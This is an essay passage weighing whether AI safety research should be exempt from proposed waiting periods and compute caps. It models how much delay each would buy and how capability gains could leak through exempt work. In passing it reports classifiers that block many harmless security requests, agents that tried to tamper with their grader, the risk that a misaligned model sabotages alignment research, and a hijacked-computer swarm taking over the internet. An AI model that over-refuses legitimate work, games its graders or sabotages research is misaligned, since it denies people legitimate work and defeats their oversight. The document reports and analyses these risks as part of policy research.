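Researchers who have access to a company's model may find that it refuses their requests. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by Disclose.io, a group that campaigns for security researchers, reviews ten bills from seven states, four of which are now law. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. They do not restrict researchers or make them liable, but they also contain no safe harbour (a promise that nobody will penalise good-faith research) for authorised security work done with the help of an AI model.

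Disclose.io calls the resulting danger an inference. The bills concern disasters, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, far beyond the effects of any ordinary security test. But a developer has to act before a disaster happens, so it limits the abilities that could lead to one. This gives it one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking but might be innocent, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the system's owner agreed to the test.

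Connecticut's law is the best of the ten on this point. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised, or goes beyond what was authorised, and that impairs data or a system. An authorised test therefore isn't one of the risks the developer must plan for. But the law doesn't stop the developer from refusing to help with one.

Companies were filtering such requests before these bills existed, and Fable 5 shows how much harmless work a filter can catch. Anthropic deliberately designed its classifiers (small AI systems that screen requests) to block many requests that were probably benign. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but that classifier also flags innocent requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

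A waiting period could produce the same problem for AI safety research. A company that sold a new model during the wait would have to filter questions about training AI models to keep customers from using it for capabilities research. A student training a small model to deceive, in order to test a detector, would ask for much the same code as a student training a small model to do mathematics. The company would face a penalty for helping the second student but not for refusing the first.

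Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy for an earlier version of this problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI companies to commit to not taking legal action against good-faith safety research and not suspending the accounts of people who do it. The second commitment would protect researchers' accounts, which a copyright exemption could not do.

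Criminals might call themselves researchers. Companies could reduce that risk by letting universities or other independent bodies confirm who is a researcher, much as Connecticut's definition depends on the system owner's permission. During a waiting period, a company could let confirmed researchers past the filter and record their requests so that an auditor could check them later.

### Trusted access and its limits

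AI companies already let some outsiders use models considered too dangerous for the public. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving partners access to Mythos, which was not on general sale. Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

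However, these partners were mostly securing software, which both they and Anthropic wanted. A researcher who suspects that a company's alignment tests are misleading has less to offer the company that decides on her application. Longpre and colleagues complained that researcher access programmes reached too few kinds of people and were not independent of the companies' interests. Anthropic has opened one route for non-partners by inviting security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards through the bug-reporting site HackerOne. That helps people who attack a model from outside, but it doesn't let anyone examine the model's internal activity.

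Research on models' internal activity is already divided between insiders and outsiders. Goodfire could run its hallucination experiment on Gemma 3 because Google has published the weights, but only Anthropic's own researchers could do the test-awareness experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An exemption that worked only inside companies would widen this division, since only insiders could study how the newest models differ from the published ones.

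That matters more the longer the limit lasts. A two-week wait would make little difference to academics. During a 90-day wait or an open-ended freeze, the companies' teams could decide which problems in a new model deserved study before anyone else had seen it. Outsiders would also have trouble checking a company's claim that the model was safe. The gaps in METR's published assessment of Anthropic suggest that a few evaluators working at the company cannot fully replace outside researchers.

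A law could let a company's safety staff use a new model during the wait only if the company also ran experiments for a number of outside researchers. The weights could stay on the company's computers, which would address much of the concern about theft, but outsiders could still learn details that the company wanted to keep from competitors. The company would also have to devote computing power and engineers' time to other people's projects. Anthropic promised both to the US government in June, when it offered dedicated teams and "a significant compute allocation" for official testing and research.

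Someone other than the company would have to choose the researchers, and do so before training ended so that vetting didn't use up the waiting period. If the government also had to approve each researcher under unpublished criteria, foreign academics would have the least reason to apply.

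## Would an exemption undo the slowdown?

An exemption could undo a slowdown if enough exempt work ended up making AI more capable. How much such work matters depends on how much delay the limit would otherwise cause. Forecasters expect the waiting periods now under discussion to delay development by weeks or months, and a strict compute cap to delay it by about a year.

### How much time the limits would buy

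The AI Futures Project estimated these delays with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland gives results for two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI). The table's first two columns of delays are Lifland's, and the last is Gould and Bostock's.

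| Limit | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays are short because capabilities researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The total delay can still be longer than a single wait, because the wait applies to each new model. Häggström made a simpler calculation, assuming that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control and that nothing advances during each wait. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure.

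Anthropic's other measure, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks, has even less effect. Lifland's median estimate is that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Research also continues during those six weeks.

Lifland's figures for the waits are all medians of wide distributions, and he calls the uncertainty high. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same group's model, so they do not independently confirm his. Lifland also assumed that a 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models "with significantly greater capabilities", so a company could use smaller improvements without waiting.

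A compute cap would do more. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The intelligence explosion is the period when AI rapidly improves itself. They aren't very confident in any single detail of their proposal, and they think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

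These estimates differ in how they treat exempt work. Lifland states assumptions about when the wait starts and which models it covers. Neither assumption allows for safety teams passing capability gains to their colleagues, which would shorten the delay. Dean and Larsen's cap already covers mixed work, so exempt work should pass on very few capability gains unless companies misclassify projects.

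### How far a leaky cap would bind

The size of a leak depends on how much exempt research there is as well as on how much of it helps capabilities. Suppose a cap allows c percent of a company's compute for capabilities research, and the company spends another e percent on exempt research. If a share s of the exempt compute does as much for capabilities as ordinary capabilities research would, the company is really spending

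c + s × e

percent on capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, exempt research takes 11% of compute after the slowdown. The table compares that company with one that spends 40% on exempt research, both under a 15% cap.

| Share of exempt compute that helps capabilities | Real limit if exempt research is 11% | Real limit if exempt research is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 16.1% | 19% |
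| 20% | 17.2% | 23% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 35% |
| All | 26% | 55% |

If companies do little exempt research, most of the cut survives even if the exemption fails completely, because the hypothetical company spent 66% on capabilities before the cap. But a moderate amount of capabilities work getting through the exemption can more than double the real limit when exempt research is large. A regulator who wants much more safety research therefore needs a stricter definition of it than one who wants only a little.

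Gan assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute used for capabilities research, so a leak would raise it less than proportionally. Cutting that research's share of compute from 66% to 15% would then slow progress to about 48% of its former pace. A leak of 20% of exempt compute into capabilities research would raise this to 51% if exempt research takes 11% of all compute, or 59% if it takes 40%.

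Compute may matter more than the square root implies. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The square root would give 3.2. If the higher figure is right, a cap would cause a longer delay, and a leak would undo more of that delay.

Leaks may also get worse with time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that better algorithms make any compute that escapes a limit more powerful. Scher and colleagues estimated that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, 2 points of leaked compute could do a year from now what 6 points can do today, although a cap that worked would also slow the improvement in algorithms.

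Under a waiting period, the leak is any help from the new model that reaches capabilities researchers early, for instance through a debugging tool that a safety team built with the model. If a fifth of that help got through, a simple proportional deduction would cut Gould and Bostock's 126 days to about 100, but nobody has measured the real fraction.

The loss to safety research from having no exemption is easier to calculate. If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days and everyone had to wait 14 days to use it, safety researchers would have the newest model 88% of the time. With a 60-day wait, they would have it half the time, and with a 90-day wait, a quarter of the time.

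Gould and Bostock's explanation for the short delays also applies to safety research. If the previous model is nearly as good an assistant as the new one for capabilities researchers, it should usually be nearly as good for safety researchers too. But it can't replace the new model when safety researchers need to study the new model itself.

### Gan's model of a company's compute

An exemption from a compute cap gives safety researchers computing power as well as access. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to estimate the value of giving them more compute. Gan's economic model follows one company for 18 months, from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

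The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its risk in any month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is how capable the AI is and speed is how fast F is rising. The term h is the risk of having a model of that capability around for another month. The term k is the risk of each step up in capability, however long the step takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Adding the risk over all 18 months gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

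P = 1 − e^(−H)

Safety research adds to S with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns from studying the models it already uses. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore makes learning only about a fifth faster. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper with the same assumptions, a share 20 times as large makes learning 2.74 times as fast.

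A regulator then looks for the split of compute with the lowest probability of catastrophe. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no capability may arrive more than a year late. Keeping safety research at a steady 14.8% of compute, with the extra taken from customers, lowers the probability from 75% to 58%. Giving safety research more than a third of compute at the start, then reducing its share to 5% by the halfway point in capability, lowers the probability to 51%. Early research helps more because the knowledge protects against everything that comes later.

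The fall from 25% to 14% is the same result with a smaller starting risk, since the total H falls by nearly half in both cases.

Neither fall involves a slowdown, because capabilities research stays at 50% throughout and every capability arrives on schedule. The figures therefore don't measure the value of delay.

However, customers may not be the best source of the extra compute. Gan finds that capabilities research is a better source once it uses more than 64% of the total. According to Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so capabilities research's share could be below 64%. If it is above 64%, moving compute from capabilities research to safety research is the better option under Gan's model, and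 that is what a cap with an exemption is meant to achieve.

### When safety work also advances capability

Gan also tested a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capabilities compute. Under a fixed rule that gave safety research 14.5% of compute, this spillover raised the probability of catastrophe from 58.1% to 58.7%, which offset a small part of the improvement from 75%.

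A regulator who had known about the spillover could have lowered the probability by a further 5.4 points. Faster progress brings customers better models sooner, so they lose less under the same rule, and the regulator could have used the difference for more safety research. In Gan's model, the right response to a spillover of this size is therefore to fund more safety research rather than remove its exemption.

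That conclusion depends on what the delay is for. Gan's regulator wants to avoid a catastrophe during the 18 months and has no other use for extra time. Dean and Larsen want the year for negotiating a lasting agreement, so a leak that shortened the year would hurt them more than Gan's 0.6 points suggest.

Gan's results depend far more on how useful safety research is than on spillover. Gan set that usefulness to match a judgement from the AI Futures Project that a more cautious approach would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, treating that approach as a 12-month pause at the start. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumed, the probability at full speed is 98%, and the fixed rule lowers it to 97%. If safety research taught the company nothing, moving compute to it from capabilities research would increase the danger, because the company would spend longer with risky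 models.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, perhaps because an AI still under control could help align its successors. If the danger instead continued from its level at that point and fell only as safety knowledge grew, the probability of catastrophe would stay above 99% under the same rule. People who doubt that AI will soon solve alignment therefore have little reason to be reassured by the fall to 51%.

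### What AI can do for safety research

Experiments can partly answer whether AI can make safety research more productive. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

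This is good evidence that AI can already do useful alignment work, and it makes exempting such work more attractive. But people had already identified these failures and knew how to measure them, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. The most worrying failures may be ones that nobody has a score for. A method that works on a small model also may not work on a frontier one.

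A model could also tamper with its grader, as the agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident tried to do, and report a large improvement it had not produced. People would therefore need to check the results in a way the model could not influence.

AI does much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on this test, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

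More capable models have not clearly done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. The human figure of 77% suggests that experts often disagree, so part of the difficulty may come from the question itself.

The results suggest that exempt compute would help most with problems that people have already defined. A company could run thousands of experiments on sycophancy with little supervision. But it would still need experienced people to decide whether sycophancy was the right problem to work on, and an exemption would not increase their number. Doubling the compute for safety research might therefore produce much less than twice the progress, as Gan assumes by using a square root.

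### The case for exempting safety research

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage of AI development to make the next stage safe. Human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, so help from AI is very important. But even if AI did all the alignment work, the amount of time it had would still matter. On this view, a slowdown and an exemption make each other more useful, because safety researchers would have more time and could use AI to get more done in it.

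Amodei wants researchers to use the extra time to learn from current models, but he worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a 90-day wait that applied to safety researchers would keep them from the newest model for a quarter to a half of that time.

However, he wants an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would add only about four months. An exemption lets researchers use that time well but doesn't extend it. But his outline allows for longer waits and includes other ways to slow development, so the waiting period doesn't have to provide the whole year by itself.

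Carlsmith also notes, in support of the other side, that a simple halt is easier to design than a slowdown during which alignment research continues and officials approve further steps once they seem safe. Under an international agreement for such a slowdown, countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets to assess each other's work, and the arrangement could concentrate AI development in very few hands. One could start with a halt and work out the rules for safety research later, but Carlsmith warns that those rules might be needed quite quickly if the halt could not be complete and lasting.

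### The case against any exemption

Some opponents of Amodei's plan think safety research will not succeed in the time available. Lifland, who expects it to take many years, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the research takes that long, two months of early access to a model will not be enough, and any capability gains that leak out will bring the danger closer.

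This is a better argument for a long slowdown than against an exemption. If a problem takes many years of research to solve, researchers need to be able to work on it during those years, and a ban would leave them no closer to a solution when it ended. Lifland's own group leaves safety research outside its compute cap. The argument is stronger against a company that cites its exempt safety work as a reason to keep the slowdown short.

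The other main objection is that a model which may be misaligned should not do alignment research, because it might sabotage the research or pass on its own goals. This danger is one reason Lifland and colleagues suggested a nine-month delay. A delay that applies only to capabilities research leaves the danger in place, because the newest and least understood model can work on alignment from the first day.

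Supporters of an exemption can reply that people would check the work. The August study makes that plausible for failures that can be tested reliably, such as a model flattering its users. It is less plausible for a new theory of how to align a superintelligence, which neither experts nor current models seem able to judge reliably. A waiting period also gives little protection if the older model is misaligned too, since capabilities researchers will be using it.

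A narrower exemption would meet much of this objection. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company could use a new model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, initially 10 and possibly rising to 90. The wait would start when the company sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The rule would cover every saved version of the model, including those saved mid-training, so that a company could not use an almost finished version while the final one waited.

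In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident. For example, if a harmful model were already causing damage, the company could use a newly trained model to counter it.

Under this rule, a team could look for deception in the new model on the first day but could not ask it to invent a better alignment method. Agents like those in the August study would have to run on the previous model. If that model is only slightly behind, as Gould and Bostock assume, safety research would lose little. The loss would be greater if the new model were the first one good enough for some kind of alignment work. Researchers would then have to wait up to 90 days to use it for that work, but they could spend those days finding out whether to trust it with the work.
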